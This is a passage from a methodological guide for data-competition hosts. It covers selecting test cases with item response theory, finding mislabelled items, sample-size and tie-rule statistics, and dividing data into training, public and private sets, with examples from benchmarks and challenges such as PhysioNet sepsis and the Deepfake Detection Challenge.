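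A small test set made up of only the hardest cases can rank entries less accurately than one chosen at random. Rodriguez and colleagues found this on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, using the answers of 161 systems to 11,873 questions. They picked small sets of questions in several ways and compared the ranking on each set with the ranking on all the questions. Choosing questions by discrimination (how well they separate strong systems from weak ones), by discrimination and difficulty together, or by Fisher information matched the full ranking better than choosing at random. The benefit of using Fisher information took more questions to appear, probably because the method relies on an estimate of each system's ability, which is unreliable after only a few questions.

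The best questions for a weak system are too easy for a strong one, so a host can also give each system different questions. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues did this with a technique from computerised exams. They used the answers of 102 language models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each question in six benchmarks, then tested six other models at many points during training. After each answer, the procedure updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the question that gives the most information about a model at that level. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the same rule for tests of AI safety.

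To see whether this produced better rankings, Hofmann and colleagues used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same ability:

| Method | Average error in rank, 10 questions | Average error in rank, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, scored by percentage correct | 20.0 | 9.1 |
| Random questions, scored by estimated ability | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| Questions chosen for each model, scored by estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.3 |

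The full method halved the error with ten questions but made little difference to the ranks with 500, where nearly all of the small gain came from the scoring. Even with 500 questions, though, choosing the questions roughly halved the random variation in a model's results from one point in training to the next.

Few data competitions can copy this directly. When entrants upload a file of answers, they all need the same test set. A host who runs the entrants' programs could give each one different cases, but would then have to persuade the losers that the contest was fair. In an ordinary competition, the host can get part of the benefit by choosing test cases whose difficulties cover the full range of strengths entrants might have, as the two-bound procedure does.

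Another approach is to compare whole groups of cases. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores, divided by the average score. The noise is how much one model's score varies over the last few stages of its training, also divided by the average. They wanted to know when a ranking of small language models predicts the ranking of larger ones trained on the same data. The ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how well this prediction worked, though neither measure was much use alone.

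They then applied this ratio to MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Dropping all but the 16 subjects with the highest ratios slightly improved predictions of how the larger models ranked, by 2.6 percentage points. A host could use the same idea to compare groups of cases, such as runs with different sources. Most entries have no training stages that the host can inspect, so the host would have to measure noise another way, such as by rescoring each entry on random subsets of the cases.

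How well a test case separates entries also depends on which entries are being compared. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) ranked HellaSwag, a test of common sense, among the best of 29 test sets for telling strong language models apart. *Signal and Noise* uses HellaSwag as its example of a benchmark with scores too close together. The scores were close because the models compared were small and differed mainly in their training data. A host therefore can't assume that cases that separated one group of entries will separate another.

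All of these methods need answers from many systems. A host running a first competition may have only one or a few existing programs. That is enough to estimate roughly how hard the cases are, but not how well each one separates strong systems from weak ones. A host running a second competition can use the entries from the first.

### Wrong answers among the hard cases

The main danger in choosing hard cases is that some of them only look hard because the official answer is wrong.

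Suppose a host has 10,000 candidate cases with yes-or-no answers, and 200 of the official answers are wrong. A baseline program that gives the true answer 90% of the time will appear to fail 980 of the 9,800 correctly labelled cases and 180 of the 200 mislabelled ones. If the host keeps only these apparent failures, the share of mislabelled cases rises from 2% to 16%. A more accurate baseline raises that share further. One that is right 99% of the time will appear to fail 98 correctly labelled cases and 198 mislabelled ones, so two-thirds of the cases the host keeps will have wrong official answers.

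Land and Bikel's results suggest this is realistic. Their figures imply that about one in 15 questions in the whole collection was mislabelled or had no clear best answer. When they ranked the questions by how many models disagreed with the official answer, 73.5% of the top 200 were mislabelled, leaving aside the unclear ones. They identified wrong labels by having OpenAI's GPT-5.4 weigh the judgements of several strong AI models, so the exact percentages depend on how reliable those judgements are.

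A few bad cases can greatly change a ranking when most entries get nearly everything else right. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) cites GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 5% of which were invalid. The AI model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original questions and second from the top after other researchers revised them.

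Negative discrimination can be a sign that a case is mislabelled. Stronger entries are more likely to be right on a sound case, so its discrimination is positive. On a mislabelled case, stronger entries lose the mark by giving the true answer, while weaker ones sometimes match the host's wrong answer, so the fitted discrimination is negative. In SQuAD 2.0, the question with the most negative discrimination was "Why did demand for rentals decrease?", and the official answer was that demand for better housing had increased.

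Rodriguez and colleagues inspected 60 questions by hand, including the ten with the most negative discrimination, and found a much higher rate of errors among those ten. The check was small, and the three authors who judged the questions agreed with one another only modestly. Truong and colleagues provide stronger evidence. In nine benchmarks, they flagged questions on which success did not rise with success on the rest of the test, then had people review them. In the best case, 84% of the flagged questions had clear flaws.

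Some questions are correctly labelled but so hard that only the very best models get them right, and a host would want to keep those. To distinguish them from mislabelled questions, Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once assuming that a perfect model would always match the official answer and once assuming that it never would. They flagged the question if the second fit was better. Of the 200 questions flagged most strongly, again leaving aside the unclear ones, 95% were mislabelled. A much simpler check, which any host with ten good programs could do in an afternoon, worked nearly as well. When they ranked questions by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the official answer, 91.5% of the top 200 were mislabelled.

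Many of the errors arose because an automatic rule had assigned the labels. For example, the designers had built one set of questions so that a short answer counted as correct, even when the longer alternative was better. Others came from older benchmarks whose questions the designers had reused without checking. The rest were in questions with no single best answer, such as those with two equivalent options.

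Choosing cases that separate strong entries from weak ones also tends to remove mislabelled cases. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions when they drew 100 MMLU questions at random, compared with 0.01 when they used their adaptive method. Heineman and colleagues found that of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions had errors, ten were also among the 20 subjects with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios.

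The host should review a case with negative discrimination rather than delete it automatically. The argument that discrimination must be positive depends on the test measuring a single ability. Truong and colleagues point out that sound questions can fail the discrimination check if they require very different skills.

In the radiological search, for example, entries that do well on runs with a source may do badly on empty ones, because there is a trade-off between misses and false alarms. The second-placed team in 2018 raised fewer false alarms on empty runs than the winner did. If the hosts had fitted one model to all the runs, some sound empty runs could have shown negative discrimination. They avoided this by analysing each source type and the empty runs separately.

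When every entry fails a case, there is no difference between strong and weak entries to measure, so statistics can't show whether the case is sound and someone has to check its answer independently. The 13 unsolved challenges in *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* are safe in this respect because each contains a confirmed bug. An unsolved exam question whose answer came from one expert is much more doubtful.

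Mislabelling was unlikely in the street data, since the simulator recorded where it had put each source. The way the hosts chose their runs would also have helped with messier data. They favoured conditions in which the existing program was likely to fail, and took runs from those conditions whether or not the program had failed on them. This method keeps the share of wrong labels about the same, unless labelling mistakes are more common under those conditions. In the example, the share rose from 2% to 16% because the imaginary host picked out individual failures.

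### When the baseline decides who looks good

A host who chooses cases against one existing program may also favour entries that are different from it over entries that are better.

Suppose the baseline gets 700 of 1,000 runs right, and the host builds the test set from the 300 it got wrong. Entry E is an improved version of the baseline that gets the same 700 right and 60 of the other 300, so it would score 76% on the full set. Entry F uses a different method and gets 70% of the full set right, with mistakes unrelated to the baseline's. On the selected runs F scores 70% and E scores 20%, so F wins even though E is more accurate on the full set. Entrants who work out how the host chose the cases can raise their scores by avoiding the baseline's mistakes, even if they make just as many of their own.

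This matters more because different programs find different cases hard. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) compares families of language models, matching models of similar overall ability. For each of three other families, between 30% and 45% of the questions were noticeably easier or harder than for Meta's Llama family. A host who had measured difficulty with Llama models alone would have misjudged a good part of the test for entrants using another family. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* reports the difficulty of its challenges as measured with three AI models, all from Anthropic, and describes plans to repeat the measurement with a wider panel.

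The best remedy is to use several baselines that work in different ways. The additional baselines don't have to be excellent, as long as they make different mistakes. For the street search, a host might pair a program that compares gamma-ray energies with those of known sources with one that looks for a sudden rise in the number of gamma rays. If only one program fails on a run, its method is probably the reason, but if both fail, the run is more likely to be hard for everyone.

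The radiological hosts measured difficulty with a single program, the best available. They reduced the risk by selecting difficult conditions instead of individual runs that the program got wrong, and by keeping the full range of every factor. In the example above, E would have kept most of its advantage if the host had drawn runs from the difficult conditions, because the baseline would have got many of those runs right.

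Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers on testing language technology and concluded that whether to use typical cases or look for failures depends on the test's purpose. A host who is unsure can do both by reserving part of the test set for runs drawn at random from the superset. If an entry leads on the selected runs but trails on the random ones, the host should check whether it is better at the hard conditions or just different from the baseline.

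## Deciding how many test cases are needed and when to call a tie

Even well-chosen test cases are only a sample. If the hosts of the radiological search had drawn different runs from the same simulator, every team's score would have changed a little, and two teams with close scores might have swapped places. Before launch, the host needs to work out how many cases will keep this chance variation smaller than the score differences that matter, and what to do if two entries have scores closer than that.

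### The standard error of a score and of a gap

The usual measure of chance variation is the standard error. For an entry that gets a proportion p of n independent cases right, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If an entry gets 80% of 400 test cases right, its score has a standard error of 2 percentage points. About 95% of the time, a score falls within two standard errors of the entry's true success rate. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

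A ranking depends on the gap between two entries. If each had answered its own separate set of cases, the standard error of the gap would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²). In a competition both answer the same cases, so only the cases on which they disagree affect the gap. Suppose that only the first entry is right on b cases and only the second is right on c. The gap is then (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

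SE of the gap = √([(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n)

Anderson-Cook and colleagues published the figures needed to try this on the top two teams of 2018, for 1,847 runs with weapons-grade plutonium:

| | Los Alamos right | Los Alamos wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab right | 930 | 138 | 1,068 |
| Berkeley Lab wrong | 37 | 742 | 779 |
| Total | 967 | 880 | 1,847 |

"Right" here means the team identified the plutonium. Berkeley Lab did so on 57.8% of the runs and Los Alamos on 52.4%, a gap of 5.5 points. The formula for separate cases gives a standard error of 1.6 points, so the true gap could plausibly be from 2.3 to 8.7 points. The paired formula gives a standard error of 0.7 points and a range of 4.1 to 6.8 points. Without pairing, the hosts would have needed about 9,900 separate runs for each team to get the same precision.

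Berkeley Lab's lead on plutonium is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance in which runs were selected. It could still be partly due to tuning, because Anderson-Cook and colleagues combined the public and private test sets in their overall summaries, and some of these runs had probably been used for the public leaderboard. The standard error does not account for such tuning. Los Alamos also did better on empty runs, so a 5.5-point lead on plutonium does not establish which team was better overall.

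The same approach works for scores with partial marks. The host subtracts one entry's mark from the other's on each case, takes the standard deviation of those differences, and divides it by √n.

### Working out the number of cases

To plan a test set, the host first decides the smallest difference in performance between solutions that matters enough in practice to merit a prize. If a search team would not care whether its software found 80 or 81 sources out of 100, the host has no reason to pay for a test set large enough to detect that difference.

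The host then guesses how often two leading entries will disagree, meaning that exactly one of them is right. The best way is to run two existing programs of similar strength on the superset and count the disagreements. Failing that, published figures give a rough idea. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, ran five designs of image classifier on 12 medical tasks and found that two classifiers were typically both right on 67% of the cases. With that overlap, entries that score 80% and 79% would disagree on 25% of cases. The two radiological teams disagreed on only 9.5% of the plutonium runs.

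If g is the smallest gap that matters and d is the rate of disagreement, both written as proportions, the number of cases needed is about

n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

The 7.85 stands for the same 80% and 5% requirements as in the calculation for independent entries.

| Rate of disagreement | Cases for a 1-point gap | Cases for a 2-point gap | Cases for a 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 240 |
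| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 480 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 970 |

At the plutonium rate of 9.5%, a 2-point gap needs about 1,850 runs, which is almost exactly how many the hosts had.

These figures assume that the cases are independent, but often they aren't. Five scans of one patient give the host less information than scans of five different patients. The standard correction is to multiply the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases in each group (here, scans per patient) and r is the correlation between cases in the same group, measured on the difference between the two entries' results. If m is 5 and r is 0.1, the host needs 1.4 times as many cases.

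Even a tiny correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. The street data had only 15 places for a source, so the plutonium table has about 120 runs per place. If r were 0.01, the standard error of the gap would rise from 0.7 points to about 1.05. Berkeley Lab's lead would still be more than large enough to count as a win, but a 2-point lead would be too small. More runs at the same 15 places would help very little, so the host would do better to add places.

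The host must also allow for the number of entrants. Ten finalists make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, some pair would quite likely show a "significant" gap by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of pairs. For 45 pairs, this raises the 7.85 in the formula to about 17. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a test of AI systems that continue stories in several media, used a slightly less demanding version called Holm's correction on all 496 pairs of its 32 entries.

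For example, suppose a medical host wants to detect gaps of 2 points, expects 10% disagreement and has five scans per patient. The basic formula gives 2,000 scans. Allowing for ten finalists raises this to 4,200, and allowing for repeated patients raises it to 5,900, which requires nearly 1,200 patients. A host who can't collect that many scans should plan for a larger gap or expect ties.

### The winner's score is usually too high

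Choosing the best of many entries also inflates the winning score, because the top entry is likely to have benefited from luck as well as quality. If ten equally good entries each had an independent error of about 1 point, the top score would be 1.5 points too high on average. The effect is smaller when entries share a test set, because their errors are partly correlated.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflated the top score on 14 leaderboards of AI models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. On two other leaderboards, with only 50 tasks each, the estimated inflation was 3.1 and 3.9 points.

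They checked the correction by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring the leader on the other half. Without the correction, the leader's score was too high by an average of 2.4 points. With it, the remaining error was 0.7 points. The inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so cutting it from 0.9 points to 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified would take nine times as many tasks, or 4,500.

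### Resampling the test set to see whether the ranking holds

Formulas for the standard error get awkward when the score combines several measures. The bootstrap avoids this by using the competition's own cases to imitate a new draw:

1. Draw n cases at random from the n test cases, putting each one back after drawing it. Some cases appear twice or more, and about 37% do not appear at all.
2. Score every entry on this resampled set and rank them.
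3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
4. Count how often each entry came first, and note the range of ranks it usually held.

Each draw has to contain the same test cases for all entries, as in *What Comes Next?*, or the comparison loses the benefit of pairing. If cases are grouped, for example by patient, the host should draw whole groups.

Suppose entries A and B disagree on 13 of 100 cases, with A right on eight and B on five, so A leads by 3 points. A will be ahead in about 76% of the resampled sets and B in about 16%, and they will tie in the rest. A is the better choice, but the evidence is weak, because two equally good entries would split 13 disagreements at least this unevenly 58% of the time.

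The bootstrap can also give unreliable intervals. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested it on 24 medical tasks with 19 AI models for each type of task. They turned each model's real results into a smooth distribution with a known average, drew thousands of artificial test sets from it, and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true value. The intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases to become reliable, depending on the score and the task. Scores that average over classes, giving a rare disease as much weight as a common one, needed more cases than scores that pool everything. The "basic" bootstrap was usually the least reliable version, while the more sophisticated BCa version did well in many settings but failed badly for medians.

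The ordinary bootstrap handles near-ties badly because it treats small accidental gaps in the original scores as real. Xu and colleagues dealt with this by drawing fewer cases each time, about 270 of the 500 on SWE-bench Verified, and then rescaling the result. No version of the bootstrap can reveal that a kind of case is missing from the test set, or that entrants have tuned their entries to the test set. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) provides free software for analyses of this kind.

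### How fragile have real rankings been?

Many competitions have used far too few test cases. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 150 competitions held up to 2016, which set 549 tasks. The median task had 20 test cases, and only 6% reported a statistical test.

They then obtained detailed results for 56 tasks from 2015 in which entrants had to outline structures in medical images, and bootstrapped each one 1,000 times. With the most common score, which measures how much the entry's outline overlaps the expert's, first place was stable in 21% of the tasks. With two scores based on the distance between outlines, it was stable in 11% and 9%. In one task, the host could have made any of two-thirds of the losing teams the winner by leaving out a single test case.

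Kaggle's medical contests had more data and large prizes, but the leaders were often just as hard to separate. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) studied eight of them in *Machine learning for medical imaging*. They measured noise by how much the change from public to private score varied between entries, and compared it with the gap between the winner and an entry at the edge of the top 10%. In five contests the noise was larger than the gap. In a sixth, scores fell from the public to the private set by more than the gap, a sign of overfitting. Only two winners were clearly ahead. The method somewhat overstates the doubt about the final order, because it counts noise in both the public and private scores. But the gap was measured to an entry well below second place, so the top few must have been closer still.

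Later work suggests that researchers still often claim a lead they can't support. Christodoulou and colleagues examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 medical-imaging conference. More than 80% claimed to beat earlier methods, but at most 13% used a significance test. The typical lead was 0.01, and the median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for outlining. Where the papers gave enough detail, the team estimated the probability that the runner-up was really as good or better. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the outlining papers, and exceeded 30% in 58% and 25%, respectively. The team had to assume how often the methods agreed, but the conclusion held across a range of assumptions.

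Outlining did better with far fewer images because each outline gets a graded score, while a classification is either right or wrong. A host with few cases can therefore ask for answers that can earn partial credit.

Christodoulou and colleagues also estimated that supporting a 1-point lead in classification takes at least 4,000 images, eight times the usual 500. A host planning a competition needs more than that, because the estimate applies to a 1-point lead that has already been observed, and an entry that is truly 1 point better will show a smaller lead about half the time.

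Recent competitions report the uncertainty in their rankings more openly, and the top places are often still in doubt. In RARE25, a contest to spot early cancer in images of the oesophagus, the winner came first in 60% of resampled test sets and the runner-up in 30%, according to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026). *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), on a contest to detect false statements by AI models that interpret images, gives the probability that each entry outranks the one below it. For the top entries in English, this probability was between 0.32 and 0.45, so none was more likely than not to outrank the next.

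Some rankings are reliable at the top. *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025) describes a contest on eye scans in which the top two places were clear on one task, but the order from third to ninth was not. On a harder task, predicting how the disease would progress, no two teams differed significantly. The leading team on that task did well mainly by predicting "stable", the most common answer.

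### Rules for calling a tie

Hosts use several rules, and they can give opposite answers on the same data.

The easiest rule is to call a tie when two entries' confidence intervals overlap. *MathDuels* (2026), a contest in which AI models set each other mathematics problems, uses a version of this rule. It compares the bottom of each model's interval with the top of every other's to find the widest range of ranks the model could hold. On average, the range covered about five of the 19 places. The overlap rule doesn't account for pairing, so it produces too many ties. If Berkeley Lab had led by 3 points on the plutonium runs instead of 5.5, the two teams' intervals would have overlapped, even though the lead would have been four times its paired standard error.

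A paired test avoids that. For each pair of teams in FOMO25, a contest for AI models that read brain scans, the hosts randomly swapped the two teams' predictions patient by patient. They repeated this 100,000 times to see how often chance alone produced a gap as large as the real one. They then went down the ranking and put teams that did not differ significantly in the same tier (*Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic*, 2026). In one track, a different team led each of the three tasks, and no team was in the top tier on all of them.

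When the organisers of DREAM, a long-running series of biomedical competitions, choose the top performers after a competition, they treat methods as equivalent if the Bayes factor between them is below 3, according to Albrecht in *How To Organize A Challenge*. A Bayes factor measures how much better one explanation predicts the results than another. A simple approximation is the number of resampled test sets in which the leader beats a rival, divided by the number in which the rival beats the leader.

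By that calculation, a factor of 3 means that the leader wins three-quarters of the resampled sets that are not tied. This threshold is easy to meet. Entry A in the earlier example was ahead in 76% of sets and behind in 16%, a factor of nearly 5, so it would win outright, although it would tie under a paired test. The winner of RARE25 would probably share first place under either rule, because it came first only about twice as often as the runner-up.

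The confidence level matters as much as the method. Xu and colleagues put models in the same tier if their likely ranges of rank all shared at least one position. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified had 13 models with 80% ranges, 24 with 95% ranges and 29 with 99% ranges. Someone who could pick the level after seeing the results could decide who shared the prize, so the host should publish the rule for ties, including the confidence level, before launch.

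Entry A may be tied with B, and B with C, even though A is clearly better than C. To avoid arguments, the host can use the paired test to compare each entry only with the top scorer, and let those that are not clearly worse share first place.

With a very large test set, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. Anderson-Cook and colleagues suggest also asking whether two programs are equivalent in practice, which requires the host to decide how large a difference would matter. The host can use the gap chosen at the planning stage, and might declare an outright winner only if the lead is statistically clear and at least that large.

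### The case for a single winner

Sponsors usually want one winner to announce and one program to use, and entrants want to win. Maier-Hein and colleagues ask whether competitions should name a winner, but they accept that competing and promoting one's own method are major reasons for taking part. If a dozen teams might share first place, a strong team may not bother with the last month of work. It is also fair to argue that clear rules are enough to settle a competition, as they are in a football final, even if the better team might have lost.

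A sponsor who must install one program today should choose the top scorer, tied or not, since it is still the best guess. But a data competition is supposed to measure something, and a prize for a lead of 0.1 points encourages teams to spend that last month pursuing gains that are only noise. It may also cause legal trouble. Escalante, Guyon and colleagues (2024), in *Challenge design roadmap*, warn that in most countries a scientific contest must not depend on chance, or it may fall under gambling law. They advise hosts to check that they have enough data for a stable ranking and to consider whether to declare ties.

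The best compromise is a run-off, announced in advance, in which the leader and any entries tied with it take a second test on fresh cases. With two or three finalists, there are few pairwise comparisons to correct for, and the new scores don't include the luck that helped the finalists on the first test. If fresh cases are too expensive, a published tie-break such as speed or simplicity at least rewards something the host can use. Otherwise the tied teams can split the prize money, and the host can still announce the top scorer, as long as the published results show which other entries were too close to separate from it.

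## Dividing the data into training, public test and private test sets

The host usually divides one pool of labelled cases among the three sets, and the split determines what the winning score measures. If the private cases are much like the training cases, a high score shows only that an entry can handle similar cases. A host who wants a program for new hospitals or new streets has to keep some hospitals or streets out of the training set.

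### Four ways to divide a pool

| Division | What the host holds back | What a high private score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Cases drawn by lot | The entry works on more cases from the same sources and period |
| By group | Whole hospitals, streets or customers | The entry works on other groups of the same kind |
| By time | The latest cases | The entry works on the same sources in the near future |
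| By planned difficulty | Conditions that are harder than those in the training set, or missing from it | The entry copes with conditions for which it had no labelled examples |

Dividing the data at random is easiest and makes the public score a fair predictor of the private one. It causes problems when cases are related. Suppose a host has five scans of each patient and puts a random 20% of all scans in the test set. For 99.8% of the test scans, the training set will contain at least one other scan of the same patient, so an entry can do well partly by recognising patients. Anderson-Cook and colleagues object more broadly that when training and test sets share the same quirks, entrants can climb the leaderboard by building more complicated models that fit them.

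Dividing the data by group keeps related cases in the same set. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2020 Kaggle contest to spot videos with swapped faces. The hosts filmed paid actors and put each person in only one of the sets, so an entry couldn't succeed by learning what a particular actor really looks like. *The SpaceNet Multi-Temporal Urban Development Challenge* (2021) describes a contest to track construction in satellite images, in which the hosts divided the data by place. They retrained the top ten models and ranked them on 21 places that no entrant had seen.

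Zindi's *Uber Nairobi Ambulance Perambulation Challenge* (2020) divided its data by time. Entrants received the times and places of 6,318 road crashes from January 2018 to June 2019, and had to position six ambulances close to the crashes of a separate test period. With a random division, they could have used crashes from the day before and the day after each test case, but a real dispatcher has no data on later crashes. A single test period may be unusual, though. Traffic forecasts tested on the spring of 2020, for example, would have been scored mostly on how well they predicted the effects of lockdowns.

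The fourth method requires the host to know what makes a case hard. The hosts of the radiological search competition could use it because they had simulated every run and knew its speed, shielding and background. The resulting score is a poor measure of average real-world performance unless the host reweights the results as described earlier.

### The nested sets of 2018

In the 2018 round, the private test set covered the full range of conditions the hosts cared about. The public test set left out the hardest conditions or included fewer examples of them, and it also had gaps in the middle of the range. The training set left out more of both the hardest and the mid-range conditions.

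Leaving conditions out of the training set can test two different skills. Suppose the training runs have speeds of 1 to 5 and 7 to 10 metres per second. A test run at 6 requires interpolation between speeds the entrant has seen, while one at 13 requires extrapolation beyond them. An entry that does well at 5 and 7 but badly at 6 has probably fitted accidental details of the training runs. One that fails only at 13 may have learned a sound relationship that stops holding at high speed.

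The hosts tested extrapolation with speed, shielding and background, for which they had a good idea of what was easy and what was hard. For interpolation they used the street layouts and source positions, which they considered about equally difficult:

| | Training set | Public test set | Private test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street layouts | half | three quarters | all 8 |
| Source positions | half | three quarters | all 15 |
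| Speed, shielding and background | narrower range | wider range | full range |

"Interpolation" is a loose term here, since no street lies between two others. The test was whether an entry trained on four streets could handle a new one of similar difficulty. If the hosts used all layouts and positions equally often in the private set, only a quarter of the private runs with a source had both a layout and a position from the training set. However, all eight layouts were rearrangements of the same seven blocks, so the new streets were partly familiar.

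This design uses up data quickly. If a host drops the hardest quarter of the range for each of three factors, and then keeps half the layouts and half the positions, only about a tenth of an evenly spread pool qualifies for the training set. This is one reason the hosts needed such a large superset. A host with a few hundred medical scans could restrict only one factor, or perhaps two.

*Getting More Out of Data Competition Results with Pareto Fronts* (Anderson-Cook, Lu and Burke, 2019) describes a competition with about 10,000 training runs and 16,000 test runs, with 43% of the test runs public and 57% private. The hosts mixed the public and private runs in random order so that entrants could not easily work out which were private. A host should choose the size of the private set first, using the calculations for the smallest gap that matters, since the public set only has to guide entrants.

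A nested design can also show why an entry's score fell, because the private set includes runs under the same conditions as the public set as well as runs under new ones. Suppose an entry gets 80% on the public set, 78% on private runs under familiar conditions and 60% on private runs under new ones. The first drop, of 2 points, reflects leaderboard overfitting or chance, and the further 18 points come from the new conditions. In 2018 Berkeley Lab's public lead shrank to 1.3 points on the private runs. Overfitting could explain that, but so could a runner-up that did better on hard runs. Comparing scores under familiar and new conditions would help to tell these explanations apart.

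### What changed in 2019

The public round divided the data differently. According to Topcoder, all three sets came from the same range of conditions, but the training runs covered that range fairly evenly, the final test runs concentrated on the harder conditions, and the public runs fell in between. This was all in the rules from the start.

The 2018 winner therefore had to handle some conditions without any labelled examples of them, while the 2019 winner had to do well on hard runs after seeing examples of every kind. A government that can simulate any condition it expects might reasonably prefer the 2019 test, since in practice it would train its software on all of them. The 2018 test is better for measuring how software handles conditions nobody anticipated.

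Neither Topcoder's rules nor Ghawaly and colleagues' description of the data explains the change. One guess is that the hosts felt strangers competing for $100,000 deserved examples of everything in the test. The entrants and the scoring changed at the same time, so the results can't show which design led to better programs.

### Testing on data from somewhere new

In both rounds, the test runs came from the same simulator as the training runs. A more demanding test uses data from a source entrants have never seen. Three competitions show how much an unseen source can change the scores and the ranking.

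*Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2019 PhysioNet challenge, which asked for programs that go through a patient's records hour by hour and warn of sepsis at least six hours before it begins. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Entrants had labelled records of 40,336 patients from two American hospital systems, A and B. The hosts kept back the records of another 24,819 patients from A, B and a third system, C. During the competition, entrants got feedback only on patients from A.

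The score rewarded early warnings and penalised late, missed and false ones. A perfect program would score 1, and one that never gave a warning would score 0.

| Final place | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 | 0.345 |
| 3 | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 | 0.339 |
| 4 | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 | 0.337 |
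| 5 | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 | 0.337 |

At hospital C, all five leading programs scored worse than a program that never issued a warning. Across all entries, the rank correlation between hospitals A and B was 0.949, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Between A and C it was −0.033, so an entrant's leaderboard rank did not predict its rank at the new hospital.

The programs may not have been as useless at hospital C as their scores suggest. Reyna and colleagues also calculated AUROC, which measures how well a program gives higher risks to the cases that turn out to be sepsis, regardless of its alarm threshold. The rank correlation between A and C by that measure was 0.938, so the entries that were best at ranking cases by risk in one hospital were mostly the best in the other. A likely explanation for the bad scores is that the alarm thresholds were wrong for hospital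 C. A hospital could correct a threshold with a modest amount of its own data.

The hosts also gave the new hospital, C, only about 13% of the weight in the final score, judging by the scores in the table. If the three hospitals had counted equally, the second-placed team would have beaten the winner by 0.254 to 0.248. A host who includes a new source should decide how much it counts and publish the results for each source separately.

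In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, the public test set had 4,000 videos and the private test set had 10,000. The test material included real deepfakes from outside the project. The best model on the public set was 82.56% accurate, according to Meta AI, but the winner was only 65.18% accurate on the private set. The final top five models had ranked 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public set.

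That reshuffle is milder than it looks. Dolhansky and colleagues count 2,116 published scores on the challenge data, so even the model in 37th place was in roughly the top 2%. The public leaderboard was useful for finding strong entries but poor at predicting the winner. Winning also didn't guarantee success on later fakes. *DFGC 2021* (2021) reports that the challenge's top two models still did well on its artificial videos, but did poorly on its real-world videos and even worse on fakes from a later contest.

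The BRIGHT Challenge of 2026 provides the clearest evidence about why scores fall. Entrants were asked to outline every building in satellite images of a disaster area and label it intact, damaged or destroyed. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training data covered 14 disasters. The development leaderboard used other images of the same 14. The final test used two disasters from 2025 that appeared nowhere else in the data, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica.

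| | Development score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Development leader | 0.513 | 0.069 |
| Final winner | not reported | 0.182 |
| Hosts' baseline program | 0.184 | 0.021 |

The rank correlation between the two phases was 0.346. Although teams could submit 20 times a day during development, most of the fall in scores must have come from the new disasters rather than from overfitting to the leaderboard. The baseline, a standard program that the hosts had released with its default settings, lost 89% of its score, more than the 70–86% that the development leaders lost. Any host can check this by running an untuned baseline on every set.

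The winning team also adapted its program to the new disasters, partly by training it on its own predictions for the unlabelled test images. This seems fair here because a real response team would have the images too, though some hosts would forbid it.

### Is it fair to surprise entrants?

An entrant who spent six weeks improving their score on BRIGHT's development leaderboard was mostly getting feedback on disasters that didn't count towards the final ranking. The hosts then placed first above second by 0.182 to 0.181, based on only two disasters. An entrant could fairly complain that the feedback was misleading and that the final order was partly luck.

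The complaint about luck is correct, and adding more buildings or patients from the same places would not fix it. Suppose two programs are equally good on average, but the gap between them varies from one hospital to another with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the test includes one new hospital, the gap will typically be about 4 points either way, however many patients that hospital supplies. Averaged over five hospitals, the typical gap falls to 1.8 points, and over 16 it falls to 1 point. SpaceNet's 21 new places therefore support a much more general claim than BRIGHT's two disasters or PhysioNet's one hospital, where a win shows only which program worked best at that hospital.

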